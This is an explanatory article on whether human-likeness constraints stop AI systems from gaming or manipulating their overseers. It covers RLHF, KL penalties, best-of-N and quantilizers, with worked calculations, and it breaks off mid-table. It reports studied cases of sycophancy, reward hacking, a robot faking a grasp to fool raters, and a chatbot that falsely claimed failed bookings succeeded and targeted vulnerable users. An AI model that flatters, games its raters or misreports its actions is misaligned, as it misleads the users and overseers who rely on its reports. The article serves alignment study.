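# Does keeping an AI's actions human-like stop it from gaming or manipulating its overseer?

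## Training on human approval and keeping a model close to human behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare or rate the system's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they liked more common. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the main way developers adjust large language models before release. It is appealing because recognizing a good answer is usually easier than writing one, and much easier than defining what makes answers good in general.

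The overseer is the person or group whose judgment steers the training. A system trained on human approval can learn approval hacking, which means getting high approval in ways that do not make the work better, such as flattery, concealment or exploiting the overseer's errors. One long-standing idea for preventing this is a human-likeness constraint, which keeps the system's actions close to what humans do. The hope is that a system confined to plausible human behavior will not discover bizarre exploits or superhuman persuasion techniques. Whether this works matters in practice because developers have trained many language models with a penalty for diverging from a model of human text.

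Suppose a user believes that people use only a tenth of their brains, and asks a chatbot to comment. If users give a thumbs up more often when the chatbot agrees than when it corrects them, training on those ratings will make it agree more often, even if nobody at the company wants this. The result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when accuracy or sound judgment would call for something else. The agreeable answer still looks human, because people tell each other the same thing.

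Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a version of this case using 266 misconceptions and the reward model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. A reward model is a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. A persuasive answer endorsing the misconception outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, so these figures describe how the reward model scores polished flattery rather than average flattery. Crowd-workers, who did not hold the false beliefs themselves, also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

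It is less clear how much ordinary rating data rewards flattery. In 15,000 comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The analysis of three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests a less consistent effect. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

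### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes step by step how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. The researchers started with GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) from a large body of internet text. About 40 contractors then wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts.

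Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that a contractor would prefer one to the other.

In the last stage, an optimization algorithm adjusted the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The model being adjusted is called the policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each answer in a situation. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, with the reward model taking the place of the overseer.

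Training on human approval improved the models substantially. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Developers use human approval because it is informative about quality. Problems arise only where approval and quality differ.

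### Fooling a reward model, an evaluator or a user

A policy can earn undeserved approval from a reward model, human raters, or the person it is talking to.

Fooling a reward model means finding answers that it scores highly but people dislike. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) optimized summaries against a reward model with increasing force and had people judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavier optimization people liked them less and less. The predicted scores did not fall to match, and eventually they were anti-correlated with human preference. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward while failing at the intended task.

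Hired evaluators can be wrong too. In OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post on training from human comparisons, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The mistake came from the humans, who could not see the depth of the scene, and not from the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder case. Its summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and contractors liked the results very much. The researchers suspected that some contractors were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the policy had learned to pass that test.

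Manipulating users means changing what they believe or approve by misleading or pressuring them rather than by giving good reasons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setup, the chatbot had a booking tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. They rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setup, users sought encouragement for harmful habits, but only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for giving it. The chatbot learned to recognize and encourage that 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. Language models played the users, and the researchers had written hints of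 gullibility into their backgrounds, so vulnerable users were probably easier to identify than they would be in real life. The model behaved well almost all the time before this training, but it learned to manipulate users within a few rounds.

These failures call for different remedies. New human ratings expose an answer that fools only the reward model. They don't help with the robot hand if the new raters watch through the same camera, though better evidence or more expert raters might. An outside reviewer with the tool's log would catch the false booking immediately, but the user's thumbs-up will never reveal it. Casper and colleagues classify the problem that "Humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed" as fundamental, meaning that fully solving it would require something other than RLHF. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts reward models and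 other judges in one class of target, and tampering with the environment, such as rewriting the tests that grade a program, in another.

Some failures carry over from one target to another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn an "agreement is good" rule of thumb when people's comparisons favor answers that accept the user's premise. A policy that exploits this rule is exploiting a human error that the reward model has accurately learned.

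### KL divergence and the KL penalty

The usual way to keep a policy human-like is to compare it with a reference model, a model trained to predict or imitate human text. For InstructGPT the reference was the version that had learned from the contractors' written examples. Developers measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

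Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of zero means the two distributions are identical.

In the example of the user with the false belief about brains, suppose only two answers exist, and the reference model agrees 10% of the time and corrects the user 90% of the time. A policy that agrees half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51 nats. The divergence is 2.30 nats for a policy that always agrees and 0.11 nats for one that always corrects. The rarer an answer is under the reference model, the larger the divergence of a policy that always gives it. The divergence is infinite if the policy ever gives an answer that the reference model would never give.

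Training then maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that model. A KL budget also keeps the policy close, by setting a fixed upper limit on the divergence over a whole answer or conversation. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective with $\beta$ and its best policy, which is found by multiplying the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

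Suppose the reward model scores agreement with a falsehood as 1 and correction as 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A policy that stays at the reference rate of 10% agreement scores 0.10. One that always agrees scores 1 minus 0.5 × 2.30, or −0.15. The best policy agrees 45% of the time and scores 0.25. The penalty therefore rules out constant agreement but still lets agreement with the falsehood rise from 10% to 45%.

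The researchers who first used the penalty in RLHF on language models adopted it from earlier work, and their aims were narrower than preventing flattery. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy varied, its text coherent and on topic, and its outputs within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. Stiennon and colleagues give similar reasons. These reasons concern how a policy might fool a reward model and have little to do with how it might fool a person with an ordinary sentence.

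The KL penalty is also no longer universal. *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture by Lambert from a course on RLHF, describes current practice as using a small fixed $\beta$ or, in many recipes for reasoning models and software agents, no KL term. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 have no reference model. Lambert attributes this partly to these systems learning largely from rewards a program can verify, which are much harder to over-optimize than a reward model's scores.

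### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is a simpler method that needs no further training of the policy. The developer draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Approval only selects among answers the model produced by imitating humans. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's early proposals also combined imitation and approval.

Suppose the earlier reference model, which agrees with the user 10% of the time, is paired with an evaluator that always scores agreement higher. Under best-of-N with N = 16, the user gets a correction only if all sixteen samples are corrections. The probability of that is 0.9^16, or 19%, so the user gets agreement 81% of the time. The divergence from the reference model is about 1.4 nats, below the general upper bound for best-of-N that Beirami and colleagues proved, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats here. With an evaluator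 that prefers corrections, the same procedure would almost never select agreement. Real evaluators fall somewhere in between. When Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-N with the Claude 2 reward model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

A person could have given any of the chatbot's answers in the best-of-16 example, but the chatbot agrees with the falsehood eight times as often as its reference model. Whether it counts as human-like depends on the standard. One standard requires only that a person might have done each act. Another requires the overall mix of acts to stay close to the human mix, as with a KL budget. A stricter rule caps how much more often than people the AI may do any particular thing. Quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top fraction of actions drawn from a human distribution, obey such a cap.

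The table applies each rule to the false belief about brains, assuming people agree with it 10% of the time. The budget and cap are arbitrary values for illustration.

| What must be human-like | Rule | Highest rate of agreement allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A single act | A person could have given this answer | 100% |
| The whole distribution | KL divergence of at most 0.5 nats | About 50% |
| The frequency of each act | No answer more than twice as often as people give it | 20% |

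The single-act rule excludes gibberish that happens to score well and any trick no human would think of, but it does not limit flattery, because people flatter each other.

Measurements of real chatbots show the same gap between single answers and their frequency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often. It also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and the community votes on who was in the wrong. When the vote had gone against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human figure for those posts is zero because they were selected by the community's verdict, though individual commenters may well have dissented. For general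 advice, the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) took the human answers from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, who may be blunter than a friend would be. The size of the gap therefore depends on which humans the models are compared with.

In one of the 2026 experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or did not. AI systems had written all the replies, but the researchers told some readers that a person had written theirs and told the others that an AI had. People who read replies that took their side felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends, and the stated source did not significantly change either effect.

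## The early proposals that combined imitation with approval

In the 2010s Paul Christiano wrote a series of blog posts about keeping capable AI systems under human control, and the website Arbital hosts copies of them. In some posts he proposed training a system to take whatever action a person would approve of most, and in others he considered training it to do what the person would have done. He saw serious problems with each approach, and his attempt to combine them produced an early version of the human-likeness constraint.

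### Doing what the overseer would rate highest

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI system, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, because Arthur acts on a prediction of his ratings. Christiano later included the post in *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence setting out one approach to alignment.

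A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur would play the move that Hugh thinks best. Arthur's play would therefore be limited by whichever of them is the weaker player. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by having Arthur predict how Hugh would rate each decision if he had hours to think about it, powerful computers and many assistants. Arthur could also advise Hugh, or oversee a more capable successor.

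Christiano expected milder mistakes in exchange for the lost ability. If Hugh were apathetic and rated proposals superficially, Arthur would behave carelessly and someone would soon notice, whereas a system with a wrongly specified goal would have a reason to conceal the error. In another post on Arbital, Christiano argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that Hugh would not approve of being killed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that a system might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and do something irreversible. Christiano was unconvinced because he thought this would be an obviously bad prediction of what people approve of, and that a capable system could easily make a better one.

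Drawing on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that the design also removes one incentive to manipulate. A system that maximizes the rating Hugh will eventually give can gain by brainwashing him first, but if Hugh as he is now evaluates that plan, he will reject it. Byrnes also repeats Demski's objection that overseers cannot judge plans they do not understand, such as a nanotechnology proposal built on unfamiliar concepts.

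Hugh can also be wrong about a plan he thinks he understands. Christiano himself warned that Hugh might rate some actions highly by mistake, and that an agent that maximizes his approval might find those actions and take them. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive Hugh for this to happen, because it searches for high ratings whether or not they are deserved.

Arthur can choose badly even when Hugh makes no factual mistake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects Hugh to know whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggested that Hugh penalize risks Arthur knowingly took, and penalize a collapse far more than excessive caution.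 If Hugh gave needless caution a rating of 0.995, for instance, Arthur would turn back.

Christiano proposed to deal with actions that Hugh overrates by applying approval to Arthur's reasoning as well as its actions. If Arthur takes each step of reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step, it will not look for Hugh's blind spots, since Hugh would disapprove of the search. This would work only if training reached the individual steps of reasoning. RLHF as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT scores the finished answer, so a policy is rewarded for an overrated answer however it arrived at it. Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it.

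Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a training procedure. One learning system proposes actions, and most of them go ahead without review. Occasionally a second system can challenge a proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from other AI systems. Christiano hoped that a rebuttal from one of these systems would expose an attempt to deceive the operator. But a threat, or an attack on the operator's computer, might leave no opportunity for a rebuttal. He was unsure how well the procedure would work once the systems were much more intelligent than their users, and he named imitation as one possible remedy.

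### The copycat and the block-stacking robot

Arbital's *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does the same. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." A copycat will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do the same in its place. It also has no reason to seek approval, because training rewards it for accurate copying, not good ratings.

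Christiano thought some of the obvious objections were manageable. A person is never in the AI's situation, but they can act by remote control, so that their actions have the same format as the AI's. If the person is bad at the task, another AI system can help with the demonstration, for example by handling a robot's basic motions, and the copycat learns to imitate both of them together.

The objection he took more seriously concerns a machine that cannot do a task the way a person does. Suppose someone is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but by many natural measures the best imitation is to fail every time.

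KL divergence is one of those measures. The person never stacks slowly, so a robot that ever does has infinite divergence from the person. A robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. A guessing test gives the same ranking. An observer who sees one trial by each and has to pick out the robot's can be right every time if the robot stacks slowly, but only 97.5% of the time if it always fails.

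Christiano concluded that imitation in practice doesn't guarantee that a system will do only what its user would do. He added that people wouldn't want this guarantee anyway, because the useful behavior in this case is something the person never does. Because the robot can't match its target exactly, its behavior depends on how it approximates that target. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximization, for example by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior. But a system that maximizes a rater's score can again benefit from the rater's mistakes.

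The problem is less severe for text, because a language model can produce any sentence a person can type. But it may lack the expert's knowledge, in which case its closest imitation of the expert could be a fluent but wrong answer.

### Meeting halfway: Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Christiano thought approval suited weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suited systems powerful enough to copy human behavior. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is about the systems in between. Christiano expected practical AI to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user before it could imitate them. Approval would then be unsafe, and imitation would fail as it does for the block-stacking robot.

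This worry is plausible because imitating a person at work takes most of that person's skills, while misleading them may take only one sentence that they believe. The chatbot that learned to make false booking claims, for example, was a small model.

Arbital's *Reward engineering* lists combining the benefits of imitation and approval as a research goal. Christiano wanted a flexible training signal that a system could not satisfy in some perverse way. He proposed that the person do the task in a way the AI can copy. The design builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one model generates samples and another tries to distinguish them from real data. The work of the person, Hugh, serves as the real data. The AI, Arthur, is the generator, and a second AI system, Eva, is the evaluator.

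| Player | Role in each round | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh, the overseer | Always accomplishes the task | Get Eva to mistake his work for Arthur's |
| Arthur, the AI system | Makes an attempt, with no separate reward for accomplishing the task | Get Eva to mistake its work for Hugh's |
| Eva, the evaluator | Examines the two attempts | Identify which is Hugh's and which is Arthur's |

In the version where Christiano specifies payoffs, Eva receives 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur receives the opposite. If Eva is right with probability $p$, Arthur's average payoff is $1 - 2p$. Eva can always get half the guesses right on average by tossing a coin, so Arthur's average payoff against a competent Eva is at most zero.

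Hugh helps Arthur, the block-stacking robot, by changing how he stacks. Eva first learns that Hugh stacks quickly and Arthur does not. Hugh must stack the blocks while also looking like Arthur, so he slows down and takes ten seconds. Arthur can now match him by stacking slowly. If Arthur knocks the pile over instead, Eva will identify it as the robot every time, because Hugh always finishes the task.

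The game reaches an equilibrium when one of the players is stuck. If Eva can no longer tell Hugh from Arthur, the training has worked. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to distinguish success from failure, so Arthur must be succeeding too. The training has failed if Hugh cannot do the task while looking like Arthur and Arthur cannot do anything that looks like Hugh.

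Christiano calls what Arthur can learn in this way the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. To define it, he imagines Eva sorting all the ways of doing a task into two sets, H for those it attributes to Hugh and A for those it attributes to Arthur. The intersection can do the task if Eva cannot learn any sorting where Hugh can't use the methods in A and Arthur can't use the methods in H. For the blocks, Eva might put fast stacking in H and slow stacking in A, but Hugh can also stack slowly, so this sorting does not reliably distinguish him from Arthur.

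The intersection of Hugh and Arthur may be much weaker than either of them, even at tasks both can do. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, their intersection cannot move, because Eva can always tell walking from crawling. Christiano planned to compensate for this by bootstrapping, using AI assistants to help Hugh produce better demonstrations. He was less sure this would work here than for approval-directed agents.

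Playing the full game is laborious, so Christiano also describes how a finished system would operate. Arthur chooses an action, and most of the time the system takes it. Occasionally, at random or because another system suspects an error, the system pauses before acting. Hugh then studies the situation, asks Eva how it will judge, and produces his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva receives both actions and guesses which is which. Arthur chooses every action as if this comparison were going to happen.

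Christiano thought this arrangement made catastrophe unlikely, mainly because Arthur and Eva compete only over a guess and never optimize for results in the world. Only Hugh plans how to achieve anything, which makes a carefully engineered disaster much less likely. Eva provides some further protection. Hugh would almost certainly not do anything catastrophic, so if Eva is intelligent enough to recognize a catastrophic action, Eva can infer that it probably came from Arthur. The system can also reject any action that Eva thinks probably came from Arthur.

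This protection depends on Eva's ability, because Arthur loses nothing by taking a harmful action that she cannot distinguish from one of Hugh's. Christiano pointed out that experiments with adversarial networks had shown that the generator and the evaluator need to be roughly equal in ability. Hugh also has to understand what Eva is looking for, or he won't know how to make his work look like Arthur's.

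### Passing as Hugh is different from pleasing Hugh

The game rewards Arthur only for passing as Hugh, not for winning his approval. Flattering Hugh would gain Arthur nothing, because Hugh does not rate Arthur's action and, in the finished system, does not see it before producing his own.

Suppose Hugh is answering the users who hold the false belief about brains, and he agrees with them 10% of the time. If Arthur always agrees, Eva can tell him from Hugh 95% of the time, and Arthur's average payoff is −0.9. If Arthur also agrees 10% of the time, Eva can do no better than chance, and his average payoff rises to zero. These payoffs don't depend on how much users like agreement, so Arthur learns to flatter as often as Hugh does and has no incentive to do it more.

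Best-of-N can start from the same human-like answers and have a very different effect. The best-of-16 chatbot, which agreed 81% of the time, would average about −0.7 in the game with Eva. Choosing the most approved of several human-like proposals brings back the pressure to win approval, even though a person could have made any of them.

People have sometimes called this kind of selection imitation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William Saunders, posting as William_S, 2019) discusses a method in which many copies of a model work together as a stronger overseer. In what Saunders calls the imitation version, the overseer scores a series of candidate answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the highest-scoring one. The reinforcement learning version instead adjusts the probability of each sampled answer according to its score. With perfect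 training and unlimited computation, both versions converge on the answer the overseer rates highest.

In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that both versions sounded like reinforcement learning. Imitation would mean training the model on the overseer's own answers. Wei Dai asked what would happen if the overseer had a flaw, since long enough training would eventually find an answer that exploited it and then make that answer more likely. William_S agreed that both versions had this problem. He hoped that an overseer could check more carefully as the number of candidates grew, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but he had not worked out either idea.

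He also warned that a series of updates could make the system behave very differently from the original human demonstrators. Suppose each round of training draws two answers from the current model, keeps one that agrees with the user if either does, and trains the model to match the selected answers. If the model initially agrees with the user 10% of the time, that rate rises to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and then 97% over five rounds. Each round only chooses between answers the previous version produced, so a model can stay close to its previous version every time and still end up far from how people behave.

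### Four premises of the safety argument

Christiano's reasons for expecting safety in the game with Eva do not carry over to a system that selects for approval. Such a system draws proposals from human behavior, or from a model of it, and an evaluator chooses among them. The argument that this prevents approval hacking and manipulation needs four premises:

1. Acts that are rare among humans stay rare after selection.
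2. Human acts do not themselves manipulate.
3. The reference really is human behavior.
4. The evaluator's errors on human-like proposals are too small to exploit.

Rare acts matter because human behavior includes a little of almost everything, even elaborate fraud. If selection can make a one-in-a-million act common, the act's original rarity offers little protection. Ryan Carey made a related point in a comment on Christiano's Arbital post about robustness. He accepted that actions close to typical human ones might be good enough if a system samples them from a human distribution, as a quantilizer does. But he thought a system that optimizes over actions would probably still run into extreme solutions nobody foresaw.

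Imitating humans makes an AI unlikely to do things that people rarely do, but it does not prevent manipulation that is common among people. Salespeople pressure customers, and friends tell each other comforting falsehoods, so an AI that copied them perfectly would do the same. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for catastrophes than for flattery, since hardly anyone in Arthur's position would cause a catastrophe, but many people would flatter.

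The reference is usually a model of human behavior, so it may also differ from how humans actually behave. The block-stacking robot shows how badly even the closest available imitation can depart from the original. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that advanced imitators of humans would threaten human extinction, but a model that poses no such threat can still flatter people more than its human examples did.

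The effect of a manipulative proposal depends on the evaluator. An evaluator that recognizes flattery and marks it down will filter it out, even if the human examples were full of it. Restricting the proposals to human-like ones should make evaluation easier, because people have a lifetime of practice at judging what others tell them. It also partly answers the objection Byrnes repeats about plans the overseer does not understand, since some person could understand any plan that a person might have devised. But that person may not be the overseer. A patient often cannot check a specialist's reasoning, even though another specialist could. Even a slight preference for flattery, if the evaluator applies it consistently, will decide every choice between answers that are otherwise equally good.

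## How much rare behavior a closeness limit lets through

The safety argument's first premise is that acts that are rare among humans stay rare after selection. Whether this is true depends on what the limit measures. Suppose people giving advice manipulate the listener once in 1,000 cases, for example by inventing a deadline so that the listener agrees without thinking. Suppose also that the evaluator falls for this every time and scores the manipulative answer above all others. Few real evaluators are that gullible, but this worst case shows how much each limit could let through.

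### Quantilizers cap every act

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to agents that maximize a score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), suggests starting from actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, its estimate of how well each would serve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%. At $q = 1$ the agent imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it moves toward choosing the highest-scoring action a person might take.

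The random pick follows human frequencies, so common actions come up more often than rare ones. Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions below the cutoff get probability zero. Actions above it make up a share $q$ of human behavior, and dividing their probabilities by $q$ makes them add up to one. An action that straddles the cutoff gets a little less. So for every action,

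$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which can be any number from zero upward. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The sum on the right is the average harm a person does. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the people it draws on, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

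In the example, a 0.1-quantilizer manipulates 1% of the time, because manipulation scores highest and so falls entirely within the top tenth. If the evaluator recognized manipulation and ranked it in the bottom 90%, the quantilizer would never do it.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. Any rule that exceeds the cap on even one action breaks the guarantee, because all the harm might lie in that action. Among rules that respect the cap, the best is a quantilizer, which raises the probability of the top-ranked actions as far as the cap allows and drops the rest.

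Random choice among good options also helps when the reward signal itself is faulty. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents in worlds where some states report a false reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning could do almost as badly as possible, but an agent that found many high-reward states and picked one at random did nearly as well as possible, provided only a small fraction of the states were corrupt.

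### Best-of-N has a similar cap

Under best-of-N, the manipulative answer wins whenever at least one of the N draws contains it. If people give that answer with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N \le Np$$

If a behavior appears in 0.1% of a model's ordinary answers, best-of-N can raise that rate to at most 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 1.6% for N = 16 and 6.2% for N = 64. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the more general limit that best-of-N never makes any answer more than N times as likely. This also limits the effect of errors in the reward model. If the reward model misjudges 1% of comparisons between two ordinary answers, it misjudges at most 16% of comparisons between a best-of-16 answer and an ordinary one.

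These figures assume that manipulation always scores highest. Under the exact formula that Beirami and colleagues derive for best-of-N, a rare answer becomes more common with 16 draws only if the evaluator scores it above roughly 83% of the answers people give. A rare answer with a median score falls from one in 1,000 to about one in two million.

The cap loosens as N grows, and best-of-1,000 would return a manipulative answer 63% of the time. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that avoids this. It draws N answers, keeps the top 1/M of them, and returns one of those at random, so it is in effect a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. With 160 draws and M = 16, it picks at random from the top ten. On average the 160 draws contain 0.16 manipulative answers, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the chance of returning a manipulative answer is at most 1.6%, compared with 14.8%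 for ordinary best-of-160.

The reference page *Quantilization* on the online forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for language models, where this version needs only sampling and sorting. It can also perform slightly better than best-of-N under the same cap. Judged by the evaluator's scores, an ideal quantilizer with a sixteenfold cap beats a random answer from the reference model 97% of the time, compared with at most 94% for best-of-16.

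### A KL budget does not cap single acts

A KL budget limits an average over everything the policy does, so a policy can stay within it while making one act far more common. The cheapest way to do this is to raise manipulation to some frequency $x$ and leave the relative frequencies of all other answers unchanged. The divergence is then

$$x \ln\frac{x}{0.001} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{0.999}$$

For $x = 0.386$, the first term is 0.386 × ln 386, or 2.30, and the second is 0.614 × ln(0.614/0.999), or −0.30. The total is 2.00 nats, so a limit of 2 nats lets manipulation rise from 0.1% to about 39%. For a policy that always manipulates, the second term is zero and the first is ln 1,000, so the total is 6.91 nats.

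The table repeats the calculation for an act a thousand times rarer.

| Limit | Highest frequency if humans do it once in 1,000 cases | Highest frequency if humans do it once in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 0.001% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| Best-of-64 | 6.2% | 0.0064% |
| KL budget of 2 nats | 39% | 18% |
| KL budget of 6.91 nats | 100% | 55% |

Under the first three limits, making the act a thousand times rarer among humans makes the AI's maximum probability of doing it about a thousand times smaller. Under the KL budgets, the maximum falls by only about half, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the human frequency. When that frequency drops from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the KL divergence of an AI that always does the act only doubles, from 6.91 nats to 13.8.

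Best-of-16 has a divergence of at most about 1.8 nats, so it fits within the 2-nat budget. A policy with a measured divergence of 1.8 nats could therefore manipulate 1.6% of the time or more than a third of the time. To guarantee a rate of at most 1.6%, the KL budget would have to be about 0.03 nats, which would leave very little room for improving the answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training against an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. If the trained policy's divergence from the reference model is $K$ nats, its frequency of wrongly accepted answers can be at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ above or below the reference model's. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it rules out nothing. Closeness therefore guarantees that such answers are rare only if they are rare in the reference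 model and the divergence is small.

A KL penalty can be safer than a budget of the same size. The best policy under a penalty weights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so no answer can become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before, where $R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If $R$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the cap is 7.4, and manipulation that starts at 0.1% cannot exceed about 0.7%. But the cap grows very quickly as the penalty weakens. If manipulation scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the best policy manipulates 39% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.155, and almost always when $\beta$ is 0.05. The cap also requires rewards to have a limited range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail badly if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough.

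### Limits on acts and limits on plans

When a system acts repeatedly, the caps on its individual actions multiply. Misleading someone might take ten unremarkable messages, such as a question about their family, a compliment, or a small favor. If a person would send the required message one time in ten at each step, they would complete the sequence once in ten billion conversations.

A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each message separately can raise the probability of each of the ten steps from 10% to 100%, which makes the whole sequence certain. Each message stays within the tenfold cap, but over ten messages the caps together allow a ten-billion-fold increase. If the same cap applied to whole conversations, the sequence could happen in at most one conversation in a billion. The effect of a KL budget also depends on whether it applies to each message or to the whole conversation, though the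 difference is smaller.

| Limit | Highest frequency of the ten-message sequence if the limit covers each message | Highest frequency if the limit covers the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cap | 100% | One in a billion |
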